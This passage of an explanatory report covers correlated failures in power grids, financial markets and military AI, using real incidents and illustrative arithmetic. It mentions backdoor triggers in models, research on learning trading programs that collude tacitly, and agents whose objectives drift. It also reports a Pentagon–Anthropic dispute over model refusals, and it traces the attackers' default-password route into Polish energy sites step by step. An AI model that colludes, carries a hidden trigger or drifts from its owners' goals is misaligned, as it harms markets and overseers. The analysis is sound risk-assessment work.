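4. At 16:04 MISO's software was finally working properly again. Two minutes later another major line overloaded and disconnected, and within about seven minutes the cascade had crossed the Northeast.

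Poor tree-cutting was the shared cause of three line failures on the same afternoon, and one stalled program disabled both a server and its backup. MISO's failure was unrelated to FirstEnergy's, but together they were much worse, because each organisation might have caught what the other missed. Neighbouring companies telephoned FirstEnergy about the trouble, but its engineers saw no alarms and concluded that their own lines were fine.

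The second line tripped 27 minutes after the first, so people who knew about the first could have acted. The task force estimated that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the last line failed would have prevented the wider blackout.

No AI was involved, but AI alarm triage could fail in much the same way, because the screen is quiet both when the tool has stopped working and when there are no alarms to show. One inexpensive safeguard is to send a test alarm through the whole chain every minute and sound a buzzer if it doesn't arrive. This would detect a program that has stopped running, but not one that passes the test alarms and ranks the real ones too low, so engineers also need a way to see the unfiltered list.

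### 2024: data centres with the same settings

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a piece of lightning protection failed on a 230-kilovolt (kV) line there. Most faults clear by themselves, so the line's automatic controls correctly tried several times to put it back into service. This fault had not cleared, and the result was six faults in 82 seconds, each of which made the voltage dip for less than a tenth of a second.

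Data centres have batteries to carry them through brief voltage dips. According to NERC's incident review, some of their power systems also counted the dips, and after three within a minute they switched to backup power and stayed there until someone reconnected them by hand. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, which control room staff had not expected. Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and voltage to about 7 per cent above normal, and engineers had to switch off equipment that was holding the voltage up.

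No one lost power involuntarily, and the grid had spare capacity. The dips were a common trigger, but the loss was so large because many sites reacted in the same way. They shared a protection setting that made sense for each building on its own. AI played no part in the decision to disconnect, though demand for AI computing is one reason these sites are multiplying.

#### Why the average loss is misleading

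Suppose a grid serves 20 data centres of 75 MW each, and each has a 1 per cent chance of disconnecting when there is a fault nearby. (These numbers are illustrative.) The expected loss per fault is

20 × 75 MW × 0.01 = 15 MW.

This is true whether the data centres disconnect independently or all together. What changes is how the loss is distributed:

| In a given fault | Independent | All together |
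|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 15 MW | 15 MW |
| Chance that at least one disconnects | 18% | 1% |
| Chance of losing 225 MW or more | 0.1% | 1% |
| Chance of losing all 1,500 MW | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1% |

If there are ten such faults a year, the second grid loses 1,500 MW about once a decade and the first never does. If only a tenth of the disconnections come from the shared setting (a beta factor of 0.1), the full loss still happens about once a century.

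In both cases, each owner would record one disconnection in every 100 faults. The grid company can tell the cases apart only by comparing the owners' logs or asking for their settings. Settings are better because they also show which faults are dangerous. If every site disconnects after three dips in a minute, the 1 per cent is an average of faults with one dip, which disconnect no sites, and faults with three, which disconnect them all. The company could then look for lines near data centres that reconnect repeatedly and change the number of reconnection attempts.

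A larger grid can withstand a larger sudden loss of demand. ERCOT has estimated that the Texas grid could lose about 2,600 MW of demand at once and keep its frequency below 60.4 hertz, which leaves some margin before generators start to disconnect. If twenty such data centres disconnected at once, they would account for more than half of that 2,600 MW.

In September 2025 NERC issued an alert with recommendations on how to model, study, test and connect large loads, including data centres. Companies had to reply to it but didn't have to adopt the recommendations. The alert is arguably more relevant to correlated risk than the white paper, because it deals with how large numbers of sites behave at the same moment.

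### 2025: the Iberian blackout

Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission companies, calls it the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E's briefing on the official investigation, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes a combination of causes and no single root cause.

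Reactive power flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work, and it strongly affects voltage. Lightly used high-voltage lines produce it, which raises the voltage. Generators and coils called shunt reactors can absorb it, which lowers the voltage.

That morning the grid had begun to oscillate. Engineers damped the oscillations, but their measures reduced the power flowing through the lines, so the voltage rose. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors while the voltage was low, and reconnecting them by hand took time. By 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, and the conventional power stations didn't control the voltage effectively either.

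Then generators started to disconnect:

| Time | Generation lost | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW | Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW | Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW | Five provinces, including Segovia and Huelva |

The Iberian grid lost 2,010 MW of generation in 20 seconds. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and caused more plants to disconnect. By 12:33:21, the peninsula had lost its AC power lines to France and Morocco.

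The shared cause was high voltage acting on plants with similar limits. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Meyer-Tien, in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, notes that generators could already disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, which left almost no margin. EPRI (2025), an American power industry research institute, said in a presentation a few weeks after the blackout that solar, wind and battery plants on that grid were usually set to disconnect after about a second at about 1.11 times the normal voltage (444 kV). ENTSO-E adds that many protection settings departed from the requirements or didn't suit the grid's needs, so some plants may have disconnected sooner than they should have.

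The share of the loss that came from these settings is uncertain. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April'* (2026) quotes the investigators as saying they couldn't establish why some plants disconnected, because the owners had no fault recordings.

According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, the transmission companies' calculations had shown the grid to be N-1 secure all morning. But the N-1 rule tests only for the loss of one element, and here dozens of plants responded to the same voltage. The emergency defences didn't fit the problem either. Spain and Portugal automatically cut off customers, which is the right response to a shortage of power. But cutting demand also lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

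*INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), which reproduces part of the final report, states that Spain's voltage was more than 10 per cent above normal for 16 seconds during this event. The European scheme for classifying incidents counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so this one was too short to qualify.

ENTSO-E does not list an AI system among the causes. If anything, the case supports more automation, since faster switching of the shunt reactors might have helped, and ordinary automatic controls could do that. An AI operator switching the reactors would need testing on days when many plants are close to their limits, because one wrong switch could then trip them all.

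### 2025: one way into many Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during snow and freezing weather, attackers damaged control equipment at about 30 Polish wind and solar farms and attacked two heat and power plants. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* and the *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, both by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, give unusually full accounts.

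Every farm had a FortiGate security device, which staff and contractors used for remote access. Each device was reachable from the internet and required only a password. Companies in the industry often use the same accounts and passwords at many sites, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to several farms. Much of the equipment inside the farms' networks still had the manufacturer's default password. At most of the farms, the attackers used these passwords to load corrupted software onto the controllers that link the farm to the regional grid company, and the controllers then kept restarting.

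The farms kept generating, but the grid companies could no longer monitor or control them remotely. CERT Polska says that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. The failures were strongly correlated but affected little generating capacity. If larger plants or many more farms had used the same passwords, losing them all at once could have destabilised the grid.

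At the larger heat and power plant, which supplies nearly half a million customers, security software blocked the attackers' data-destroying program. The smaller plant heats the homes of 50,000 people, and the attackers reached it by a route that CERT Polska had never seen before:

1. They entered a wind farm's network through its FortiGate and took over a mobile router there.
2. The router had access to a private mobile network that the regional grid company used to communicate with its sites. From 18 December the attackers searched this network for other devices.
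3. They found a controller at the heat and power plant that still had its default password, and went through it into the plant's own network.
4. On 29 December they stopped the controllers that ran a steam turbine and the water treatment system.

Staff restored the plant quickly, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. Contractors were working there that day, so the company first assumed they had made a mistake. It learned otherwise only because CERT Polska knew about the other attacks and looked further. Without that investigation, the company's fault log could have listed a coordinated attack as an isolated human error, which is a risk for any assessor who estimates dependence from such logs.

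The private network's settings let any device on it contact any other. CERT Polska found this to be common in Poland and advises companies to trust such a network no more than they trust the internet. The wind farm and the heat plant would have looked unrelated in an inventory unless it recorded the mobile network they shared.

AI played a very small part in the attacks. The attackers also hit a manufacturing company, where they used a script that CERT Polska thinks an LLM largely wrote, partly because its comments made no sense. The script overwrote only parts of each file, apparently to save time, but this was slower than overwriting the whole file. CERT Polska doesn't report any AI-written code at the energy sites. The attackers relied mostly on default passwords there, and an AI operator connected to the same equipment would be exposed to the same weakness.

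### Batteries, chargers and thermostats that follow one signal

The arithmetic for the 20 data centres applies to any group of devices that react to the same thing. Suppose 30 companies each own a 50 MW battery and all use one vendor's AI software. At 6 p.m. the software forecasts high prices, and all 30 batteries sell power at full output, 1,500 MW in total. At 7 p.m. it forecasts falling prices and sends a command to recharge. If all the batteries switch at once, the grid goes from receiving 1,500 MW to supplying 1,500 MW, a swing of 3,000 MW without any battery failing. That swing is as large as the whole reserve that continental Europe keeps for sudden losses.

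Household devices can also cause sudden jumps in demand when many of them start together. If 200,000 electric cars start charging at 7 kilowatts when a cheap night rate begins, demand rises by 1,400 MW. With thermostats, the jump can come after a delay. Air conditioners normally run at different times, so if there are 500,000 units that each use 3 kilowatts when running, and a third are on at any time, they draw 500 MW. A power company can save that 500 MW during a heatwave by switching them all off for an hour. But when the hour ends, every house is warm and nearly every unit starts at once, drawing almost 1,500 MW in total. This creates a second emergency, with demand almost 1,000 MW higher than before the switch-off, an increase about twice the original saving.

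Germany had this problem without AI. Its rules once required solar panels to disconnect when frequency reached 50.2 hertz, which was harmless while there were few of them. Once there were several hundred thousand, a small disturbance could have removed thousands of megawatts at once. From 2012, Germany had to modify more than 300,000 installations, partly by giving them different thresholds. In Spain, ENTSO-E found that some generators with no limit on how fast they could change output affected the voltage about as abruptly as switching a piece of grid equipment would.

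A common signal can be useful, because grid companies want devices to respond together in a shortage. Many owners of large batteries also sell through markets where the grid operator sees the batteries' schedules in advance and can limit them. The greater danger is a large, fast response that nobody planned for, which is more likely with home devices because grid operators usually can't see them.

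AI makes it harder to identify which products will act together. An assessor can look up a fixed threshold in the manual, but software that learns when to charge may reach the same decision as a competitor's product because both use similar price and weather forecasts. The assessor can test for this by running each vendor's software in a simulator with the same day of prices and weather, then adding up the changes in power minute by minute. If products from five vendors all switch to charging within the same two minutes, having five vendors offers little protection.

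The grid company can then treat everything that moves together as one element under the N-1 rule. For the 30 batteries, it would check whether the grid could survive a 3,000 MW swing as well as the loss of its largest power station. If it couldn't, spreading out the response is probably cheaper than buying more reserve. Britain already requires new home chargers to wait a random time, by default up to ten minutes, before responding to a signal. The 1,400 MW from the cars, spread over ten minutes, would arrive at about 140 MW a minute, which power stations can follow much more easily.

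## Assessing financial markets

The 30 batteries that all recharge at 7 p.m. are traders as well as grid equipment, and a price forecast makes them act together. Traders in shares and bonds can also react together, and their reaction changes the price they are reacting to. When many programs sell, the price falls, which can force other traders to sell.

### How similar trades turn into forced sales

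A sell-off of this kind would go through five steps:

1. Several firms use trading models that resemble each other, and bad news comes out about a group of companies.
2. The models interpret the news in the same way and sell the same shares within seconds.
3. Market makers, the firms that earn a small margin by always offering to buy and sell, take the first sales. Then they cut their prices or stop buying.
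4. Funds that bought these shares with borrowed money have now lost part of their own capital. Their lenders demand more cash as security (a margin call), or the funds' own risk limits tell them to hold less, so they sell too.
5. Their sales lower the price again, and the next group of funds gets margin calls.

The first two steps are a common cause, and the last two are a cascade. The third compounds the damage, because each sale moves the price further once the market makers have pulled back. AI is needed only for the first two steps, so a fund that doesn't use AI and has no view on the news can still get a margin call.

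To see how much the similarity matters, suppose 100 traders each buy or sell one unit, and either is equally likely. Purchases and sales partly cancel out, and market makers have to absorb the difference. The typical size of that difference (its standard deviation) for n traders is

√(n + n(n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between any two traders' orders. If they act independently, this is √100, or 10 units. If ρ is 0.3, it is √(100 + 9,900 × 0.3), or about 55 units.

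Adding traders helps only if they are independent:

| Traders | Typical net order, independent | Typical net order, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 100 | 10 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 548 |

With 1,000 independent traders, the typical imbalance between buy and sell orders is about 3 per cent of all orders. If the traders' orders have a correlation of 0.3, the imbalance stays near 55 per cent, however many traders join.

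The same 55 units and the same correlation of 0.3 can arise in two very different markets. In one, each trader has about a 55 per cent chance of following a shared signal and otherwise decides alone. The net order is then close to 55 units almost every day, and market makers can plan for it. In the other, everyone decides alone on seven days out of ten and all 100 traders follow the same signal on the other three, so only this market has days when everybody sells.

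The 0.3 is illustrative. The error correlations between language models cannot replace it because they describe wrong answers to test questions, not orders in a market.

#### Adding borrowed money

Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own and has borrowed $40 million, so it holds $50 million of shares, five times its capital. If the shares fall 4 per cent, it loses $2 million and has $8 million of capital left. To get back to five times its capital, it must cut its holdings from $48 million to $40 million by selling $8 million of shares, four times its loss.

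Suppose funds like this together hold $10 billion of the same shares, and every $1 billion of sales lowers the price by 1 per cent. A first fall of 1 per cent costs them $100 million and forces $400 million of sales, which lowers the price by another 0.4 per cent. This is the simple cascade model with m = 0.4, so the total fall is 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 per cent.

| Shares the funds hold in common | Price fall for each $1 billion sold | m | Total fall after a 1% shock |
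|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1% | 0.4 | 1.7% |
| $10 billion | 2% | 0.8 | 5% |
| $20 billion | 1% | 0.8 | 5% |
| $20 billion | 2% | 1.6 | The formula no longer applies |

In the last row, selling continues until outside buyers step in, lenders agree to wait, or the funds have nothing left to sell. Similar trading models could make this scenario more likely by leading more funds to buy the same shares. If the market makers also use similar models, they could all pull back at once.

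### Three precedents

Markets have already had accidents in which computer programs sold together, reacted to each other, or traded by mistake. None of the three best-known cases involved a language model.

#### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, many American hedge funds that picked shares by computer lost large sums within three days. The broad market rose on the first two of those days, so anyone watching the main share indexes would have seen little wrong.

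Hedge funds don't publish their trades, so *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulated a simple strategy of the kind they used, which buys yesterday's losing shares and bets against yesterday's winners. It lost 1.2 per cent on Tuesday, 2.8 per cent on Wednesday and 2.9 per cent on Thursday, then gained 5.9 per cent on Friday. The strategy had become less profitable over the years as more money followed it, and Khandani and Lo reasoned that funds had borrowed more to keep their returns up. At the leverage they assumed, a fund would have lost about a quarter of its capital over the three days to Thursday.

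"What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?" suggests that at least one large fund sold its shares quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages. The sales hurt every fund with similar holdings, and some of those had to sell as well. A fund that could wait until Friday would have ended the week down about 7 per cent, while one that had to sell on Thursday would have missed Friday's rebound and taken the full loss.

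The explanation fits the pattern of losses well, but Khandani and Lo stress that they inferred it from a simulation. The episode is still the closest precedent for AI herding, because the funds had chosen their shares separately and no fund could have told from its own records how many others held the same ones.

#### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share indexes that were already down about 4 per cent fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, gave their account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

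A large investment fund wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold positions for seconds, bought some of the contracts and then traded them among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours.

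The futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Meanwhile, market makers in individual shares had pulled back, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of moments earlier. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

Some dispute that the fund's order was the main cause. The exchange pointed out that the order made up only a small part of the day's trading, and a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty in 2016 to placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on that day. According to the regulators, though, the fund's program followed its instructions exactly. Analysts using STPA might have found the problem beforehand by asking what would happen if trading volume rose for a reason other than more buyers.

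#### Knight Capital in 2012

Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lost about $440 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, by its own first estimate. The SEC later put the loss at more than $460 million.

According to the SEC's 2013 order, a Knight technician failed to install new software on one of the firm's eight order-routing servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched this function on, so when the market opened, the eighth server started running it. The function no longer kept count of the shares it had already bought or sold, and Knight's system made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

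Knight's engineers then suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers still held the old function, so they began to run it too. The attempted repair spread the fault from one server to all eight, making it a common-cause failure.

Knight Capital survived only because other firms invested $400 million within days. The damage to everyone else was small, and traders on the other side of Knight's orders made money, so the case is weak evidence about correlated risk between firms. It is much better evidence about access. An inventory could have accurately listed the old function as "not in use" until 9:30 that morning, but the dormant code would have done no harm without permission to send live orders.

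### What experiments with AI traders have found

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), the economist Alejandro Lopez-Lira built a simulated stock market in which language models trade with each other. He gave each model a role, such as a value investor, who buys shares that look cheap, or a momentum trader, who buys shares that have been rising. The models kept to their roles whether or not this made money, and the market produced both bubbles and periods when prices moved towards the share's underlying value. Lopez-Lira argues that if many firms gave similar models similar instructions, the models would place similar orders, which could become dangerous.

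In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied a different danger, collusion between trading programs. Their simulated traders have some information about an asset's true value. If one of them trades aggressively on this information, it moves the price and reduces everyone's profit, so the group earns most when all of them hold back. The traders are simple learning programs that try different actions and repeat the most profitable ones. They learn to hold back even though they can't communicate and nobody tells them to cooperate.

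Trading programs can learn to avoid aggressive trading in two ways. When there is little random trading by others, a program can tell from the price that a rival has traded aggressively. It learns to respond by trading aggressively for a while, which makes the rival's move unprofitable. When there is a lot of random trading, an aggressive trade sometimes loses money through bad luck. The program then underrates that action and rarely tries it again. All the programs make this mistake because they learn in the same way. The resulting market is less liquid, and its prices contain less information.

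The second mechanism is more worrying for an assessor because it requires neither intelligence nor awareness of rivals, though it does require the programs to learn in similar ways. The evidence so far comes from a simulated market with much simpler programs than a modern trading firm would use.

A Federal Reserve study, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), looks more reassuring. It repeated classic experiments on herding with language models in place of people. Each participant gets a private clue about an asset's value, sees what earlier participants did, then decides how to trade. People often ignore their own clue and follow the crowd. The AI agents did this less and made more rational decisions, which suggests that AI advice could reduce bubbles.

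The result had limits even within the study. When explicitly instructed to maximise profit, the agents could be led to herd when following the crowd was rational. They also showed some human biases, presumably learned from human-written text.

#### Why the results can all be right

The Federal Reserve experiment tests imitation among traders, whereas Lopez-Lira's argument concerns the danger of a shared input, which does not depend on traders copying one another.

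Suppose an asset is worth more than its price, and a clue about its value is correct 70 per cent of the time. If 100 agents each get an independent clue and follow it, about 70 buy and 30 sell, and the majority is almost always right. If all 100 read the same news report and interpret it in the same way, they share a single clue, and there is a 30 per cent chance that they all sell an asset they should buy. The agents in both cases rely on their information and ignore the crowd, as a rational trader should, so the added risk comes from sharing the clue.

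The agents in the herding experiments also had no lenders. The funds of August 2007 probably sold because they had borrowed, not because they saw others selling and panicked. A more rational trader with the same loan would have had to sell too.

Instructions and training also matter. Lopez-Lira's models are instructed to play a role, while those of Dou and colleagues learn from profit and loss. A trading firm could well combine the two approaches, and it isn't clear which results would then apply.

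Together, the experiments make it plausible that AI traders would reduce everyday herding but make rare joint sell-offs more likely. An assessor who looked only at whether markets had become calmer since firms adopted AI could wrongly conclude that the risk of joint sell-offs had fallen.

### Speed in a crisis

Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024) that AI could speed up financial crises. When a shock hits, a bank or fund must decide whether to stay in the market or get out. Staying is profitable if most others stay, because shares are cheap, but if most others leave, the first to leave gets the best price. AI can make this decision much faster than a committee can. The shock fades quickly if the AI systems at many firms predict that the others will stay, but if they predict that the others will leave, a crisis that once took days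 or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours.

The argument is theoretical, but crises have become faster even without AI agents. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew about $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed it that morning. AI agents that moved their customers' savings at the first sign of trouble would make bank runs even faster.

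AI shortens the time to harm, but authorities still take about as long to notice a problem and decide what to do. Danielsson and Uthemann want authorities to use their own AI and to set up emergency lending that starts automatically under certain conditions. This would save time, but a bank that knows exactly when help will arrive may take more risk. Speed can also help a market recover, as it did in 2010, when buyers came back within minutes.

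### What central banks have seen and what they fear

The Bank of England has warned about AI traders for longer than most authorities. In a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall considered what would happen if neural networks chose and carried out trading strategies (Hall, 2024). Hall is an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for threats to the whole financial system. The law firm Ashurst summarises his two main worries as a brittle, highly correlated market and trading agents whose incentives conflict with the public good.

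In October 2025 he told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Both statements can be true, since the first was about current use and the second about what agents could do.

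Others at the Bank of England take a similar view. On 1 April 2026 its Financial Policy Committee said firms had not yet deployed advanced AI in ways that posed systemic risk, but that this could change rapidly, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In *Agents of change*, a speech to a forum of central bankers at the end of June, Breeden (2026), the deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. She warned that agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they responded similarly to the same prompts or triggers, especially if their objectives had drifted. She also doubted that a person could realistically approve every action an agent takes.

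The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups, and that common technologies and providers are tying financial firms more closely together. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. The Bank is also concerned that agents could move deposits so quickly that banks and regulators would have little time to respond, even if each agent did what its owner wanted.

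A survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October gives some idea of how much freedom agents have. Business Quarter lists these shares of firms:

| What the firm's AI agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Take actions within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Operate with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Operate with broad autonomy | 2% |

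The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the detailed answers come from 105 firms and describe only those firms. Two per cent of them is about two firms. The figures cover agents of every kind, including those that answer customers or summarise documents, so they don't show how many can place trades. The number of firms is also a poor measure of the risk, since two very large firms could pose more risk than fifty small ones.

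According to Mint (2026), the US Federal Reserve warned in its November 2026 report that similar models at many firms could synchronise trading and amplify volatility in a crisis. A year earlier, the Federal Reserve (2025) said that generative AI in trading could both increase and decrease stability, which is a fair summary of the experiments.

The same report included a survey in which 87 per cent of 23 market contacts named AI as a risk, up from 50 per cent in the spring. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) describes worries mainly about cyberattacks and AI companies' finances, so the survey does not strongly support the warning about trading. A fall in AI share prices or a default on AI debt would be a risk even if every trader were human.

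#### Which parts have happened

Forced selling is an observed harm that still occurs. The Bank of England cites market intelligence that hedge funds contributed to a rise in French government bond yields in 2026 by cutting their borrowing. Many of these funds follow similar strategies in several countries, but the effect on other markets, including British government bonds, was limited.

AI traders could deepen a sell-off by making the same trade on the same news, but nobody appears to have published a confirmed case of this in a real market. If AI agents had already made a sell-off slightly worse, it would be hard to tell, because each firm can see only its own orders and public trade records don't show whether a person or a model made each trade.

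The warning is still worth taking seriously because most of the conditions it describes already exist. Investors hold crowded positions and use borrowed money, and events in 2007 and 2010 showed how these can disrupt markets. Similar AI agents with authority to trade are not yet widely used, but the Bank says that could change quickly.

### Testing whether trading models act alike

The Financial Stability Board's indicators can show a supervisor which firms share a model provider, but not whether the firms' models place similar orders. To find out, the supervisor can adapt the simulator test for battery software and have several firms run their models on the same day's news and prices. The correlation between the orders may be very different on calm days and bad ones, so the test should include both.

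Choosing the bad days takes some care because a language model's training data probably covers the flash crash. The model may recognise 6 May 2010 and buy because that data shows that prices recovered. Testing it on invented news, or on events from after its training, would give a fairer result.

A replay also leaves out the feedback, because the recorded prices don't respond to the models' orders. To capture it, the supervisor needs a simulated market. The Bank of England is building one, called Project Logos, with the Bank for International Settlements and the Bundesbank, in which AI agents act as portfolio managers. Breeden says the aim is to learn which features of an agent's design could cause herding. She also wants such work to test remedies, including limits or kill switches that would slow or stop trading across a whole market.

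A single firm can't run this test because it doesn't know what its competitors hold. It can still estimate how much it would lose if every fund with similar positions sold first, and check whether its lenders would let it hold its positions through the sell-off.

Firms also need a way to stop their own systems. Hall said in 2024 that every trading algorithm needs internal stop limits and human oversight with a kill switch, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. Knight would have benefited from one. But if 50 market makers all set their programs to stop after the same 5 per cent fall, each firm protects itself while the market loses its buyers when they are most needed. Germany's 50.2 hertz rule had the same flaw, because it made solar panels disconnect at the same grid frequency.

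Rules that halt trading across the whole market can fail in a similar way. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7 per cent fall. It closed them twice within four days, the second time less than half an hour after opening. Investors seem to have sold early for fear of being locked in, and the regulator suspended the rule that week. The five-second pause of 2010 worked much better, perhaps because it was long enough for trading programs to stop reacting to each other but too short to make investors rush to sell.

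## Assessing military systems

Armed forces have less room to correct a mistake than traders or grid companies do, because they cannot undo a missile strike the way exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the flash crash of 2010.

Military systems have opponents who look for shared weaknesses. Ordinary testing can miss a visual pattern that fools a drone's image-recognition model, just as it can miss a hidden trigger phrase in a language model. An enemy who finds the pattern can paint it on every truck and fool every drone that uses the model. The enemy has good reason to save such a discovery for a war, so years of trouble-free use in peacetime are weak evidence that a system is safe.

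Much of the evidence is secret, even from people inside the armed forces. If secrecy rules prevent the staff of two programmes from telling each other what software they use, a defence ministry may not know that both programmes depend on the same model. At least one assessor needs clearance to read both programmes' software inventories.

### What is publicly known about military AI

In 2026 armed forces use AI mainly for intelligence analysis, targeting support, planning and office work. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, as a tool that searches drone images and video for potential targets. Thunderforge, a project led by Scale AI, uses AI agents to help staff draft and test plans. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a site where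 its staff can use commercial chatbots for research and drafting.

US forces used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to an Al Jazeera report cited in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Claude also supported US operations in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It isn't publicly clear whether the model helped choose targets or only summarised documents.

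In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by an AI system called Lavender before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants and said analysts examine each target independently. If the magazine is right, human approval did little to check the system's suggestions.

There seems to be no complete public count of suppliers, but only a few are large. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the AI developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share its main cloud contract, which dates from 2022. Those four were also the first companies that Britain designated as critical to its financial system. Military clouds run in separate data centres from commercial ones, so an ordinary outage might not reach them, but a flaw in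 software shared with commercial clouds could.

### Two sensors and one interpreter

The United States tries to confirm a missile attack with two kinds of sensor that have different weaknesses. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and ground radars later detect the missiles in flight. In 1983, Soviet satellites falsely detected five American missiles, probably because of sunlight reflected from clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning a false alarm, and Soviet radars later detected no missiles.

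Suppose each kind of sensor gives a false alarm in 1 of 1,000 checks. If the false alarms are independent, both occur together in 1 of a million checks. Now suppose one AI system interprets both feeds and causes 5 per cent of each sensor's false alarms, so that the beta factor is 0.05. The probability that both give a false alarm is

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² = 0.000051,

or about 1 in 20,000. With one check an hour, that means a joint false alarm about every two years instead of every 114. (These numbers are illustrative, and no government is publicly known to use one AI system in this way.)

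The second alarm is also much weaker confirmation when the sensors share an AI. Suppose a real attack begins in 1 of 10 million checks and always sets off both sensors. If the false alarms are independent, a double alarm has about a 1 in 11 chance of being real. With the shared AI, the chance falls to about 1 in 500. A commander who still assumes the sensors are independent would give the second alarm far too much weight.

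In November 1979, screens at several US command centres falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning computers. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, learned that the stations had detected nothing, and ended the alert within minutes. The sensors had worked independently, but the computers between them and the screens were a common cause of failure. An AI system that interprets sensor data would sit in much the same place, so each sensor needs a route to human operators that bypasses the AI system.

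An attacker could also use a shared interpreter to hide real missiles. Testing for false alarms alone wouldn't reveal this weakness.

### Losing a supplier

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over what the military could do with Claude. The Pentagon wanted the right to use it for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws, which let the government also stop military contractors from using Claude.

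The Pentagon's main argument is about reliability. It told the court that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). As evidence, it cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and a case in which Anthropic said a possible operation would break its terms of use. MeriTalk's account describes two restrictions, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out weapons development and battlefield management software.

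Anthropic says the government is using a law meant for hostile foreign companies to punish it for its public statements on AI safety. Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that the company also argues the ruling puts other US companies at risk if they refuse Pentagon demands. Seventeen former national security officials support Anthropic's request for a rehearing and say the designation could discourage developers from adding safeguards.

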